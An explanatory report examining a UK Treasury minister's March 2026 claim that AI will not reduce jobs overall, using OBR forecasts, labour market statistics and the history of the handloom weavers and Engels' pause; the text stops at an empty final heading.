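# The UK Treasury's claim that AI will not reduce jobs overall (March 2026)

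## What the Treasury minister said on 17 March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Dan Tomlinson, a junior minister in the Treasury (the UK's finance ministry), argued on Sky News that artificial intelligence would not reduce jobs "overall". That afternoon his superior, the Chancellor of the Exchequer Rachel Reeves, said she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other country in the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The two statements are connected because a government that urges employers to adopt a labour-saving technology has to explain what happens to the workers the technology replaces, and Tomlinson's explanation was that they find other work.

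New machinery takes over tasks that people used to do, but it can also lower costs, raise incomes and create new kinds of work. Whether Tomlinson is right depends on which of these effects is larger, over what period and for whom. The answer depends to a surprising degree on what he meant by "overall".

Tomlinson has been the MP for Chipping Barnet, in north London, since July 2024. When he gave the interview he was Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury, a post he had held since 1 September 2025, according to his official biography, *Daniel Tomlinson MP*. In July 2026 he also became Minister for Growth, working across the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and his brief now includes the Treasury's input to AI policy. He had earlier worked for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Resolution Foundation, according to Civil Society's *New charity tax minister welcomed after Starmer reshuffle* (2025).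 Both organisations study low incomes and living standards, so he already had some background in the subject of jobs.

### The interview

The wording comes from a report by Christopher McKeon, political correspondent of the Press Association, the British news agency. AJ Bell's *UK Chancellor Rachel Reeves prepares to commit to AI drive* carries McKeon's byline, and the text of Nation.Cymru's *Minister plays down job losses as Chancellor prepares to commit to AI* (2026) is nearly identical.

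McKeon opened with the claim that embracing AI will not lead to job losses "overall", but only the last word is Tomlinson's. Tomlinson's one complete sentence on the point, "You don't see job losses overall", was about past "big shocks" such as the industrial revolution, which he said had changed "the types of jobs that we have". The prediction about AI is therefore McKeon's paraphrase of an argument from precedent. The paraphrase seems fair, since there is little reason to bring up the industrial revolution in an interview about AI except to suggest that AI will affect jobs in the same way. But in the sentences McKeon quoted, Tomlinson never said outright that AI will not reduce the number of jobs.

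He gave three reasons. He said official forecasts, from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), show the total number of jobs rising over the next five years. He also said past upheavals on the scale of the industrial revolution did not reduce jobs overall. Finally, he said that if Britain embraces AI instead of trying to "run away" from it, the benefits will not end up "flowing to other countries", and there will be openings in Britain for people AI keeps out of work.

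He put numbers on the last of these. If a company, "rather than hiring 10 people, can hire six or seven", he said, those who miss out "have got new opportunities to go to". He was accepting that AI may cut a firm's recruitment by 30 or 40 per cent. A company can shrink by hiring fewer people without making anyone redundant, and much of the harm then falls on those still looking for a first job. Whether they find work depends on other employers, about whom Tomlinson said nothing specific. Morning Star's *Reeves banks on AI despite jobs fears* remarked that he did not say where the opportunities might be.

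### What Reeves said the same day

Reeves gave the Mais lecture, an annual address in the City of London, at Bayes Business School. Beforehand, the government announced £2.5 billion of funding under the title *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*. Although the title mentions AI, four-fifths of the money was for quantum computing. That £2 billion included up to £1 billion to buy working machines. The other £500 million was for a Sovereign AI Fund to back British AI companies. The announcement also gives a figure of more than 100,000 jobs over two decades, which is for quantum computing too. Reeves told Parliament in a written statement, published in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), that the AI money would come out of existing departmental budgets.

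In *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) described a four-part AI strategy covering computing capacity, support for British firms in fields where they can compete, faster adoption across the economy, and jobs. She was much more careful about jobs than her minister. She said she knew people were worried that technological change might threaten good work for themselves and the next generation. She promised "new and better jobs", training for as many as ten million workers, and a new AI Economics Institute to monitor the labour market, so that "working people are made better off, not losing out". She also warned that "there will be bumps in the road". She did not say that the total number of jobs would hold up. Her written statement describes AI "creating good jobs that pay well" but does not mention the total.

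Tomlinson made a prediction about the number of jobs, while Reeves stated an aim about how well people will live. Working people could be better off even with fewer jobs, if wages rose enough or the state shared out the gains, and could be worse off with the same number of jobs if the new ones paid less than the old. Stating an aim also has an advantage for a Chancellor, because events cannot prove it false as they can a prediction.

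By November ministers were making a smaller claim again, this time about the present. In a written answer for the Department for Work and Pensions, UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), Andrew Western said there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". That could be true even if Tomlinson is wrong about the years ahead.

### The labour market in March 2026

In British politics, "jobs" can refer to several different numbers. The employment level is the number of people in work. The employment rate is the share of a population in work, and the headline UK figure covers people aged 16 to 64. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. The labour force consists of people in work and people who are looking for work and available to start. Someone without a job who stops looking for one is counted as "economically inactive" rather than unemployed,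 as are retired people and students who do not want a job.

Two days after the interview, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) released its figures for November 2025 to January 2026. They showed 34.31 million people in work, 388,000 more than a year earlier. Unemployment had also risen, by 323,000 to 1.87 million, and the unemployment rate was up 0.8 percentage points to 5.2 per cent. The employment rate had barely changed, at 75.1 per cent. The labour force had grown by roughly 700,000 over the year, partly because fewer people of working age were inactive, so employment and unemployment could both rise. A minister could therefore have truthfully said that week that more people were in work than a year before, even though more people were also looking for work and not finding it.

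The rise in employment that the minister cited is less certain than it sounds. The figure comes from the Labour Force Survey (LFS), a household survey that has had trouble getting enough responses, and the rise of 388,000 has a margin of error of plus or minus 298,000. ONS cautioned in its labour market overview that the survey had been getting better at reaching people in employment, so part of the apparent growth may come from better measurement. Employers' tax returns, which ONS considers the most reliable count of employees, show that the number of payrolled employees fell by 109,000 over the same period. Another series counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs is counted twice. It stood at 36.6 million in December 2025, down 266,000 on the year, though nearly all of that fall was in self-employment.

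These figures matter for Tomlinson's three people who leave to find other openings. The ONS put vacancies at 721,000, or about 2.6 unemployed people for each one. The figures don't show anything about AI, however. The economy had failed to grow in January, and the war in Iran was pushing up the price of oil.

Young people were in the worst position. In the last quarter of 2025 the unemployment rate among 16 to 24-year-olds was 16.1 per cent, or 739,000 people. That was the highest rate since early 2015, according to Full Fact's *Youth unemployment is not at its ‘highest ever’ levels*, which corrected an opposition claim that it had never been higher. The rate had been 13.8 per cent in mid-2025, according to Reuters' *Rising UK youth unemployment tests government over wage pledge* (2026), which covered a dispute over the minimum wage, as the government was phasing out the lower rate for younger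 workers. In her lecture Reeves called youth unemployment "far too high" while discussing welfare and training, well before she turned to AI.

McKeon wrote that people feared major job losses, above all among graduates and in junior white-collar posts. A month later, the polling firm Opinium ran a survey for King's College London's *AI and the future of work*. More people viewed AI negatively than positively, and many were undecided. Parents were much more likely to be worried than excited.

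### Four meanings of "overall"

"No job losses overall" can mean at least four things:

- More people will be in work than are in work today. This is a statement about the employment level, and a growing population tends to push that up whatever happens to technology.
- The employment rate will be no lower than it is now. This allows for the size of the population.
- There will be no fewer jobs than there would have been without AI.
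- There will be no lasting loss. Jobs may go for a while, but the economy makes them good once the transition is over.

Displacement is work that people once did and machines now do, not counting any new jobs. The net effect on jobs is the number AI creates minus the number it eliminates, compared with what would have happened without AI. The firm Tomlinson described, which hires six or seven people instead of ten, is an example of displacement, but his claim that the others have somewhere to go is about the net effect.

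In a hypothetical country of 10,000 adults, 6,000 have jobs and 300 are looking for one. Over five years the adult population grows by 5 per cent, and without AI employment would grow at the same rate. AI displaces 300 workers and creates 100 jobs, and the remaining 200 people keep looking for work.

| | Today | In five years, without AI | In five years, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
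| In work | 6,000 | 6,300 | 6,100 |
| Looking for work | 300 | 315 | 515 |
| Employment rate (all adults) | 60% | 60% | 58.1% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 4.8% | 7.8% |

A minister in this country can correctly announce that 100 more people are in work than five years ago, even though the country has lost 200 jobs to AI and unemployment has risen from under 5 per cent to nearly 8 per cent.

In this example the loss shows up in the employment rate, but that will not always happen. If the rate would otherwise have risen to 62 per cent, AI could hold it at 60 per cent and the published figures would not show the loss. A critic could also wrongly blame AI for a fall in the rate for all adults in an ageing country, where the rate falls as people retire.

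McKeon's sentence is most naturally read as a comparison with a world without AI, because "lead to" implies a cause. This reading is also the hardest to test, because statisticians can count how many people have jobs but can only estimate how many would have had them without AI.

The claim that no loss will last has a different weakness, since it usually comes without a date. If the 200 people in the example all find work by year fifteen, the claim is true, even though some of them may have spent a decade without a job. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* gives a version of the claim with numbers. The institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, estimates that AI could eventually displace between 1 and 3 million UK jobs, with a peak of 60,000 to 275,000 in a single year. It expects unemployment to rise at first in every scenario it modelled,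 and later gains to offset the rise. The institute calls the yearly numbers modest beside the 450,000 jobs that the UK has lost in an average year over the past decade. Both figures are yearly job losses, so they can be compared, but if AI's losses come on top of the ordinary ones, the upper estimate means about 60 per cent more job losses in the peak year.

Tomlinson's arguments do not all support the same reading of the claim. People judge the industrial revolution in hindsight and over generations, so as a precedent it could at most support the view that AI will cause no lasting loss of jobs. The story of the ten hires is about the net effect, but he assumed the gains elsewhere without showing them. The forecast of more jobs in five years is direct evidence only that employment will rise. It would be evidence of AI's own effect only if the forecasters had estimated employment both with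 and without AI.

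## The official jobs forecast he relied on

The forecast Tomlinson cited was two weeks old when he gave the interview. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 3 March, puts the number of people in work at 34.2 million in both 2025 and 2026, rising every year after that to 35.2 million in 2030. He therefore had the direction right. He spoke of jobs while the OBR counts people in work, but this difference doesn't affect the argument.

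The OBR describes its central forecast as an estimate of the middle of a range of possible outcomes, and considers results well above it about as likely as results well below it. It still expects employment to rise. The main problem with using the forecast to defend AI is that most of the extra million workers come from a larger population, and the OBR did not estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate or create.

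### Where the extra million comes from

The OBR's figure for people in work rests on three others. One is the adult population, meaning everyone aged 16 and over, which depends on births, deaths and migration. Another is the participation rate, the share of those adults who either have a job or are looking for one. The last is the unemployment rate. Put together:

people in work = adults × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

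The OBR expected 58.1 million adults in 2030, a participation rate of 63.3 per cent and an unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent. Multiplying the first two gives a labour force of 36.8 million. Subtracting the 4.1 per cent who are unemployed leaves 35.3 million people in work, which matches the published 35.2 million apart from rounding.

In the forecast, employment rises mainly because the adult population grows, from 56.7 million in 2026 to 58.1 million in 2030. Participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, falls slightly as the population ages. Unemployment peaks at about 5.3 per cent in 2026 and then falls, which slightly more than offsets the drop in participation, so the employment rate for all adults rises from 60.4 to 60.7 per cent. This rate is much lower than the headline rate of about 75 per cent because it includes pensioners. The rise starts from a low point, since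 the OBR expected the rate to fall in 2026 before recovering.

If the employment rate had stayed at 60.4 per cent, the additional 1.4 million adults would still have meant about 0.85 million more people in work. The higher rate adds only about 0.17 million, so population growth accounts for roughly five-sixths of the total increase. The OBR does not publish this split, which comes from multiplying its rounded figures. The second decimal place is therefore unreliable, but the rounding error is too small to change the finding that population growth is by far the larger part.

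The OBR says migration is the main driver of that population growth. It assumed that net migration would average 235,000 a year between 2026 and 2030. The employment total therefore depends partly on visa rules, student numbers and emigration, which have little to do with technology.

A recent revision shows how sensitive the OBR's employment forecast is to migration estimates. Its March figure for employment in 2030 was 0.2 million lower than the figure used in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), published the previous November. In between, the ONS had changed how it estimates emigration by British nationals. The new method put their average net outflow from 2021 to 2024 at 92,000 a year, compared with 6,500 under the old method. The OBR assumed the higher outflow would continue, which removed about 200,000 adults from its population projection for 2030. At the average employment rate,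 that means about 120,000 fewer workers, probably more than half of the revision.

A recount of emigrants cut the OBR's jobs forecast by more than 100,000 people, although no employer had laid anyone off. The OBR also judged that the change would not affect output per person. The forecast total is therefore a poor measure of how a technology affects work.

### What the OBR assumes about AI

In July 2025 the Chancellor was asked in a parliamentary question to have the OBR model a scenario in which AI speeds up productivity. Reynolds (2025), in *Economic Situation*, replied as Economic Secretary to the Treasury that all judgements in the forecasts were for the OBR, including estimates of AI's impact. That is the proper arrangement for an independent forecaster, and it means that the first of Tomlinson's three grounds depends on the quality of the OBR's work on AI and jobs.

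The OBR had done some work on productivity. Its *Briefing paper No.9* (2025), published alongside its November 2025 forecast, explains how it forecasts output per hour, and Annex B sets out its central assumption about AI and alternative scenarios. The central assumption is modest. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) stated in October that AI will be adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, roughly the end of the five-year forecast.

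The OBR's upper figure is much higher than that. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), published four days after the briefing paper, gives it as 0.8 percentage points within ten years. Most of the effect would come in the second half of that decade, after the five years Tomlinson discussed.

In March the OBR expected productivity growth to reach 1.0 per cent a year by 2030, with AI contributing 0.2 points, or about a fifth. If AI added that much in each of the five years, an hour of work in 2030 would produce about 1 per cent more than it would without AI. The boost builds up gradually, so the gain implied by the forecast is smaller.

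All of this affects how much each worker produces. The formula for the number of people in work has no term for AI, and the OBR did not adjust participation or unemployment for it. In March the OBR wrote that the effect of technologies such as AI on the labour market was "not yet clear". Neither of its 2026 forecasts contains a separate estimate of jobs lost or gained because of AI.

The forecast could have reflected a lasting loss of jobs only through its equilibrium unemployment rate, the rate to which the OBR expects unemployment to return once the economy is neither overheated nor slack. The OBR put this rate at 4.1 per cent. It estimated that the economy would produce 0.9 per cent less in 2026 than it sustainably could, and that this shortfall would disappear by 2030. In the central forecast, unemployment falls back to 4.1 per cent as the shortfall closes, whatever AI does to particular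 firms or occupations in the meantime.

So the argument from the forecast is close to circular. Tomlinson wanted to show that workers whom AI keeps out of one job will find another. The OBR assumed that unemployment would return to normal, which amounts to assuming that these workers will find other jobs, or at least that AI will not stop unemployment from returning to normal.

The OBR's assumption is still some evidence, because it reflects the judgement of an independent forecaster. The OBR considered whether technology was permanently raising unemployment, and decided that the rise over the previous year was probably due to ordinary weakness in the economy. It could have raised its equilibrium unemployment rate on account of AI and chose not to. But this was mainly a judgement about why unemployment had risen so far, so it is weaker evidence of what more capable AI systems might do by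 2030.

The OBR's description of the weak patch should have made the minister more cautious. It said that people entering the labour force were struggling to find work because employers were hiring so little, and that especially few employees had been moving into new jobs. Tomlinson's own example, a company that hires six or seven people where it used to hire ten, would produce the same pattern in the figures. The OBR blamed weak demand for labour in a sluggish economy, which was the more natural explanation in March 2026. But hiring data alone can't show whether a company is recruiting less because sales are poor or because software does the work.

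### Four other paths for unemployment

Because it was unsure, the OBR also modelled four alternatives to its central forecast. In two, the rise in unemployment is cyclical and passes as the economy recovers. In the other two it is structural, which means the equilibrium rate rises and unemployment stays high even after the recovery. The table shows the average yearly change in government borrowing compared with the central forecast.

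| Scenario | Unemployment | Real GDP against the central forecast | Borrowing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical upside | Back to 4.1% by 2027-28 | Higher at first, then the same | £16 billion lower |
| Cyclical downside | Peaks at 6.8% in 2026-27, back to 4.1% by 2030-31 | Lower at first, then the same | £20 billion higher |
| Technological displacement | Equilibrium rate rises to 5.5% | The same | £9 billion higher |
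| Higher labour costs | Equilibrium rate rises to 5.5% | Lower | £15 billion higher |

The technological displacement scenario is the one relevant to Tomlinson's claim. In this scenario, firms adopt technology that does work people used to do. The remaining workers each have more equipment and software, so they produce more. The OBR set this gain to exactly offset the lost workers' output, which leaves GDP the same as it would have been without the displacement. Pay does not rise with productivity, so the gains go to profits and workers receive a smaller share of national income.

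The scenario needs only a fairly ordinary productivity gain, not machines that can do everything, provided that the gain comes from replacing people and that nothing else in the economy takes them on. Moving unemployment from 4.1 to 5.5 per cent removes about 1.5 per cent of the people in work, so those who remain must each produce about 1.5 per cent more than in the central forecast. At 0.2 percentage points a year, AI would take seven or eight years to add that much. (This calculation, too, is not the OBR's.)

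That proviso makes the scenario extreme, because cheaper production would normally lead to at least some extra output, and here there is none. The OBR did not assign a probability to this scenario or any of the others, so it would be wrong to say that the government's forecaster expects AI to cause mass unemployment. But the OBR did consider lasting displacement a serious enough possibility to estimate its cost.

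Most of the cost to the government comes from lower tax revenue. GDP is unchanged, but income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less heavily. In the March forecast, income tax and National Insurance (a payroll tax on employers and workers) together raise about £535 billion in 2025-26, while corporation tax raises £99 billion. The OBR estimated that receipts would be £6 billion a year lower on average, after counting the extra corporation tax, and that welfare spending would be £3 billion higher. By 2030-31 public debt would be higher by 1.3 per cent of GDP.

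In November 2025 the OBR first published a more optimistic scenario, in which productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 1.0 per cent. It gave a larger or faster boost from AI as one way this might happen. Borrowing in 2030-31 would then be about £50 billion lower. That figure isn't directly comparable with the £9 billion in the displacement scenario, because it covers a single year rather than an average and assumes a larger productivity gain. But the reason borrowing falls in this scenario and rises in the other matters to a Chancellor who wants the fastest adoption of AI in the G7. Here the productivity gain adds to the work everyone was already doing, whereas in the displacement scenario it only replaces work that some people have lost.

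In the last scenario, unemployment is also 5.5 per cent, but the cause is the higher cost of employing people rather than new technology. The OBR had in mind the recent increase in employers' National Insurance, which it estimated would add just under 2 per cent to payroll costs, and real wages growing faster than productivity. Unemployment figures alone would therefore not be enough to establish that AI was to blame. One would also have to look at output per worker and profits, both of which rise relative to the central forecast if technology is the cause.

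### Fewer jobs and a rising total

In the hypothetical country of 10,000 adults, employment rose even though AI had eliminated jobs. The displacement scenario shows that the same could happen in Britain. The March forecast for 2030 has 35.2 million people in work and 1.5 million unemployed, a labour force of 36.7 million. If the labour force stays that size but unemployment is 5.5 per cent instead of 4.1 per cent, about 34.7 million people are in work, about 0.5 million fewer than forecast.

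Employment was 34.2 million in 2026. It would have risen by half a million in four years even in the scenario where half a million people lost their jobs to technology.

The loss would have to be about twice as large for employment in 2030 to be no higher than in 2026. Unemployment would then reach 6.8 per cent, or 2.5 million people, a million more than in the central forecast. The rate peaked at 8.4 per cent after the financial crisis of 2008. The job losses here are net, so they can't be compared directly with the Tony Blair Institute's estimate of 1 to 3 million displaced jobs.

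The other headline figures would not help much. The March forecast already put unemployment at 5.3 per cent in 2026, so a rise to 5.5 per cent would hardly look like a technological upheaval. Half a million people would be missing from work, but in the statistics this would look like an incomplete recovery. The employment rate for all adults would fall from 60.4 per cent to just under 60, though mostly because of ageing and lower participation.

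The OBR cautioned that a lasting rise in unemployment would probably also lead more people to stop looking for work, so employment would fall by more than the rise in unemployment. The figure of half a million does not include this extra fall.

The displacement scenario is the closest the OBR has come to publishing a comparison of employment with and without AI, but it only illustrates what a given loss would cost. The OBR chose the 5.5 per cent figure and worked out the consequences, but did not assess whether AI would lead to it.

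### The October 2026 forecast

The OBR finalised its March forecast just before the conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. By the autumn, oil and gas prices and interest rates were higher than it had assumed, and migration was lower. The OBR published a new forecast alongside the Budget on 28 October, but the jobs figures changed less than these differences might suggest.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
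|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in work, March (millions) | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.2 | – |
| People in work, October (millions) | 34.2 | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Unemployment rate, March (%) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | – |
| Unemployment rate, October (%) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The forecast total still rises by a million over five years, from 34.4 million in 2026 to 35.4 million in 2031, so Tomlinson could repeat his point today. The rounded figure for 2030 is the same as in March, but the OBR cut the unrounded figure by about 0.1 million. Unemployment now takes longer to recover. It peaks at just above 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2027, slightly lower than in the March forecast but a year later, and does not return to 4.1 per cent until 2031. The OBR expects 0.2 million more unemployed people in 2028 than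 it did in March.

Population growth accounts for even more of the forecast rise in employment than before. The OBR expects the number of adults to rise from 56.8 million in 2026 to 58.4 million in 2031. Dividing the employment figures by those totals gives an employment rate of about 60.6 per cent in both years, so nearly all of the extra million people in work come from growth in the adult population. Migration now accounts for a little under half of that population growth, because the OBR lowered its forecast for net migration by about 70,000 a year.

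The outside forecasts that the Treasury collected in August put unemployment in 2030 at 4.9 per cent on average, against the OBR's 4.3 per cent. In a labour force of nearly 37 million, that is a difference of about 220,000 people in work. The OBR thought the likely reason was that other forecasters assume a higher equilibrium rate. It did not suggest that they had AI in mind. On the outside average, unemployment hardly falls at all, so much of the improvement the OBR forecasts for the later years depends on its assumption about the equilibrium rate.

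Even the forecast's starting point is open to doubt, because the OBR takes its employment figures from the Labour Force Survey, which showed employment still growing in 2026 while payroll data and business surveys pointed to a weak labour market. The survey's unemployment rate had just fallen, but the OBR gave weight to the other sources and judged that unemployment would keep rising for a while.

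The October forecast fits Tomlinson's prediction better than Reeves's promise. A million more people may be in work by 2031, but the OBR expects average earnings to rise no faster than prices in 2027 and 2028. In 2029-30 household income per person, after tax and inflation, would be only 1 per cent higher than before the pandemic. Energy prices are the main cause of the near-term squeeze. Even without any displacement, the OBR also expects firms to rebuild their profit margins by raising pay a little more slowly than productivity grows. This is a mild version of what happens to wages in the displacement scenario.

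The OBR kept the productivity boost from AI of 0.2 percentage points and again called its scale and timing highly uncertain. It cited an ONS survey in which 30 per cent of businesses reported using at least one kind of AI in September 2026, up from 15 per cent two years earlier. It then looked for signs of AI in the output of different industries. From late 2024 to mid-2026, output per worker grew by 7.6 per cent a year in information and communication, compared with 5.6 per cent in the years before the pandemic. In professional, scientific and technical services, which include law and accountancy, it grew by 3.7 per cent, up from 1.1 per cent.

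That is what one would expect if AI had begun to matter. But growth in output per worker also sped up in hotels and restaurants, from 1.1 to 3.2 per cent, and in shops and wholesalers, where the OBR thinks AI has probably had less effect so far. In finance and insurance, which involves a lot of desk work that AI does well, growth slowed from 2.5 to 0.3 per cent. Hotels and restaurants employ many low-paid staff, so higher payroll taxes and minimum wages may have pushed them to manage with fewer people, which would fit the scenario of higher labour costs better than that of technological displacement. Output per worker can rise because a business sells more or because it employs fewer people, and these figures don't show which happened. The OBR drew no firm conclusion and said it would keep watching the evidence and considering how to reflect it in its productivity and employment forecasts.

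It did not rerun the displacement scenario, in which technology replaces workers. In its list of risks for October, it repeated the borrowing figures for the two cyclical scenarios from March but did not mention the cost of the displacement scenario.

Even the effect of AI that the OBR does include will be hard to detect. In September the ONS published a new method for estimating how many hours people work, which makes more allowance for holidays. On the new figures, output per hour grew by 1.0 per cent a year between 2010 and 2024, compared with 0.4 per cent on the old ones. That revision of 0.6 percentage points a year is three times the boost that the OBR expects from AI, though it came too late for the October forecast and barely changes output per worker.

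## The argument from the industrial revolution

Tomlinson's second ground was historical. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Past technologies changed the kinds of work people did without lowering total employment.
2. AI is a technology of that sort.
3. So AI will not lower total employment.

Tomlinson stated only the first premise. According to Nation.Cymru, he acknowledged that big shocks had brought "changes in the amount of jobs" before saying there were no losses overall. He probably meant that employment eventually recovers, not that it never falls.

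On that reading the first premise is true of Britain, although it leaves out what happened to pay. The second premise is much weaker, and advances in AI during 2026 weakened it further.

### Employment in Britain since 1760

In *The Future of Work* (2018), Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England, charted the UK's unemployment rate and the share of its population in work from 1760 onwards, under the heading "Little evidence of technological unemployment over long term". According to City AM's *We've nothing to fear from job-killing automation*, Andy Haldane, the Bank's chief economist at the time, also found that about half the population has a job, much as in the early nineteenth century, even though output per worker has grown by 1.1 per cent a year since 1750. Growth at that rate multiplies output per worker about eighteen times over 265 years. If people today wanted no more than their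 ancestors had in 1750, one worker in eighteen could produce it all. The rest still have work because people wanted much more.

Population growth accounts for roughly 70 per cent of the increase in employment in Great Britain between 1841 and 2011. Vision of Britain's *Total employed in all industries*, which draws on the census, shows 6.9 million people in work in 1841 and 29.0 million in 2011. The population rose from about 18.5 million to 61.4 million, so the share in work went from 37 to 47 per cent. (The 1841 employment figure is probably too low, because Victorian censuses missed much of women's paid work.) Had the share stayed at 37 per cent, employment would still have reached about 23 million. Population growth also accounts for most of the increase in employment in the OBR's forecast.

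Tomlinson was also right that the types of jobs changed. According to the ONS's *After 170 years of labour market change*, farming and fishing employed 22 per cent of workers in Great Britain in 1841 and now employ 1 per cent of those in England and Wales. The share working in services rose from 33 to 81 per cent.

The premise fails over shorter periods. UK employment was 0.9 million lower in 1984 than in 1979, and 1.1 million lower in 1995 than in 1990, according to the Chartered Institute of Housing's table *Measures of employment and unemployment in the UK*. Recessions caused most of both falls, and employment later passed its old peak each time. But Haldane, who grew up in Yorkshire, recalled in a speech republished by the Bank for International Settlements that the early 1980s slump hit the county while steel, textiles and coal were contracting. More than 3 million people in the UK were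 out of work. Employment could fall a lot and not recover within five years, the period of the forecast Tomlinson cited.

The last two decades look better. Deloitte's *Machines* compares the number of people in more than 400 kinds of job in 2004 and 2024. Shrinking occupations lost 3.5 million jobs, including 600,000 secretarial ones, while growing occupations gained 8.5 million. The number of IT professionals more than doubled and the number of coffee shop workers tripled. Deloitte puts the rise in total employment at 16 per cent, but the UK population grew by nearly as much. Employment therefore kept pace with population as smartphones, online shopping and the first wave of machine learning spread, but grew little faster.

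A count of workers also leaves out how many hours each one works. Before Parliament passed the Factories Act of 1847, even women and teenagers in textile mills commonly worked twelve hours a day. A full-time week in Britain is now under 40 hours. Each person now works far fewer hours, which is part of the reason machines did not reduce the number of people with jobs. This change was mostly a benefit, and hours could fall again with AI, but workers and their unions had to fight for the earlier cuts.

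Britain is also a favourable case because it industrialised first and sold much of the output abroad. Cotton goods rose from 6 per cent of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent thirty years later. They put hand spinners and weavers in India out of work, and British employment figures do not include those losses. In the third ground, about benefits "flowing to other countries", Tomlinson acknowledges that a new technology can create jobs in one country at another's expense.

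### The handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth involves spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn. Inventors mechanised spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which families still did at home on handlooms. Weaving paid well, and many former spinners took it up. This is a good example of what Tomlinson had in mind, with workers moving into other well-paid work after machines took over their old jobs.

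Then factories began to install power looms. There were 2,400 in 1813, about 14,000 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. The table gives Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the cotton industry. Pay is in old pence (d), with 240 to the pound.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240d | 99d |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121d | 124d |
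| Both groups together | 274,000 | 366,000 |
| Average weekly pay | 200d | 108d |

Employment in cotton rose by a third in fourteen years, while average pay nearly halved. A minister in 1820 could truthfully have said that the industry had lost no jobs overall. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings bought 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

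For the first couple of decades, the power loom mainly lowered handloom weavers' pay, and they kept going by working longer for less. Most of the jobs disappeared later. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the number of handloom weavers at 240,000 in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Anyone relying on employment figures to detect the weavers' hardship would have noticed it a generation late.

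The weavers stayed partly because they had nowhere better to go. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. No other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take so many people. Some weavers also refused to give up working at home, at hours they chose, for the discipline of a factory. Historians disagree about how much that refusal mattered.

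The economist David Ricardo made an argument much like Tomlinson's while this was going on, but later withdrew it. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying that his opinion had changed considerably. He left no clear account of why, but Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind. Some historians read him as still expecting demand for labour to recover in the long run. His first view fitted the spinners well but failed for the weavers, in the same industry and within about thirty years, so there is reason to be cautious about applying it to a different technology two centuries later.

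None of this refutes the first premise. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are much gloomier about the period than Tomlinson, agree that employment grew across a wide range of industries and that there was no mass unemployment.

### Engels' pause

The weavers did unusually badly, but workers in general also waited a long time for higher pay. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

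Allen thinks the pause was part of how industrial growth worked. The new technology required mills and machines, which raised the return on capital and the share of national income that went to profits. Factory owners reinvested much of their profits. Around the middle of the century the stock of capital caught up with what the technology required, and wages then rose along with output. Other historians put more weight on bad luck and bad policy. The Napoleonic Wars and a run of poor harvests made food expensive, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson add that the early machines mostly replaced workers without creating new tasks for them, and that workers could not vote or legally bargain collectively.

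Economic historians also dispute whether the pause happened as Allen describes it. Crafts recalculated Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840 and found that output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46, and that real wages rose by 18 per cent using Allen's own price index. He also lists two newer estimates of the rise in real wages, 35 per cent and 46.5 per cent. If the higher one is right, there was no pause. But Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind either estimate, and Allen rejects the higher one outright.

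Crafts's main objection is that Allen used the wrong prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought, which was mostly food. But an employer cares about wages relative to the price of what he sells, and the price of manufactured goods such as cotton cloth was falling fast. An employer could therefore have to sell more and more cloth to pay a weekly wage that bought the worker hardly any more bread. Crafts argues that the split of national income between workers and owners has to be measured using the prices of what the country produced. On that basis labour's share was 56 per cent in 1800 and 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 per cent. In Crafts's account profits did rise, but at the expense of landowners.

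So Crafts would date any pause to the late eighteenth century and consider it shorter and shallower. He attributes the slow growth in pay to slow productivity growth and rapid population growth, which in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

The two sides disagree more about who gained than about how workers lived. Crafts measures the purchasing power of average earnings with Allen's series, which rises by only 14 per cent in the sixty years from 1770, a period longer than a working life. This slow growth is a poor precedent for Reeves's promise to make working people better off, though it does not contradict Tomlinson, who talked only about the number of jobs.

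### New kinds of work

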